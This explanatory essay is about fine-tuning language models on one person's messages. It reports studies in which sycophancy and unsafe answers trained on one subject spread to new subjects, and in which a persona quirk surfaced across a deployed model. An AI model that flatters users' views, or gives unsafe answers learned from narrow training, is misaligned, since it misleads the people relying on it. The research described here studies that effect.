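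For each pair of subjects, the five models fell close to the same line, despite differences in training time and other settings. The researchers tested the formula by fitting it on four models and predicting the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers, so the relationship is less reliable for some behaviours than for others.

Training settings such as the learning rate mostly moved a model along its line, so settings that reduced spread also reduced learning. When the researchers changed which layers they trained, the slope of the line changed. Training only the first three layers on medical questions gave a slope β of 0.63 for home repairs, compared with 0.37 for training only the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the models were about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the one they had trained on.

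A particular person's opinions may not spread in the same way. A sycophantic model needs no new information to answer a new question, because the user's message shows which view to flatter. If Ruth is agreeable, a model trained on her messages might be agreeable about assisted dying too, but whether she supports it depends on facts and experiences that the training text may not contain. The study also didn't compare the model's answers with a real person's. It measured how often a behaviour appeared on a new subject, and a model can score 100% on that while getting all of Ruth's opinions wrong.

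Training can make an imitation worse if a trait spreads to situations where the speaker wouldn't show it. Ruth may joke constantly with her friends but never about dying patients, and a model that learned joking as a general trait would joke about them too. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a case in which a quirk trained into one persona could surface throughout a deployed model.

### The missing comparison

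A direct test would start with a group of people who provide their messages and answer questions on a range of subjects. The researchers would remove everything about some of those subjects from the messages, then make three versions of the same model for each person. One would be given a description of the person, one would be given excerpts from the remaining messages, and one would be fine-tuned on those messages. Each version would answer the questions on the missing subjects, and the researchers would compare its answers with the person's own. The test would also need two controls, a model with no personal information and one fine-tuned on somebody else's messages.

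None of these studies trained a model on one person's words and then specifically tested whether it could predict opinions that person hadn't expressed. Guo and colleagues asked about opinions, but didn't separate the ones the volunteer had already expressed from the ones they hadn't. Chuang and colleagues tested fine-tuning on unstated beliefs, but trained on one belief from many people together. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* describes a model trained on 2.9 million individual answers from more than 400,000 participants in experiments, but its main evaluation compared overall distributions of answers.

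No one has measured over-determination in models trained on one person's words, either. Training might reduce it, because messages contain contradictions and exceptions that a profile leaves out, or the model might turn Ruth's most frequent subjects into a new caricature. To find out, researchers would need to train models of several hundred people and compare how well the same attributes predict the people's real answers and the models' simulated ones. At the $5 per person that Shi and colleagues reported, training models of 500 people would cost about $2,500, though collecting the messages would probably be much harder.
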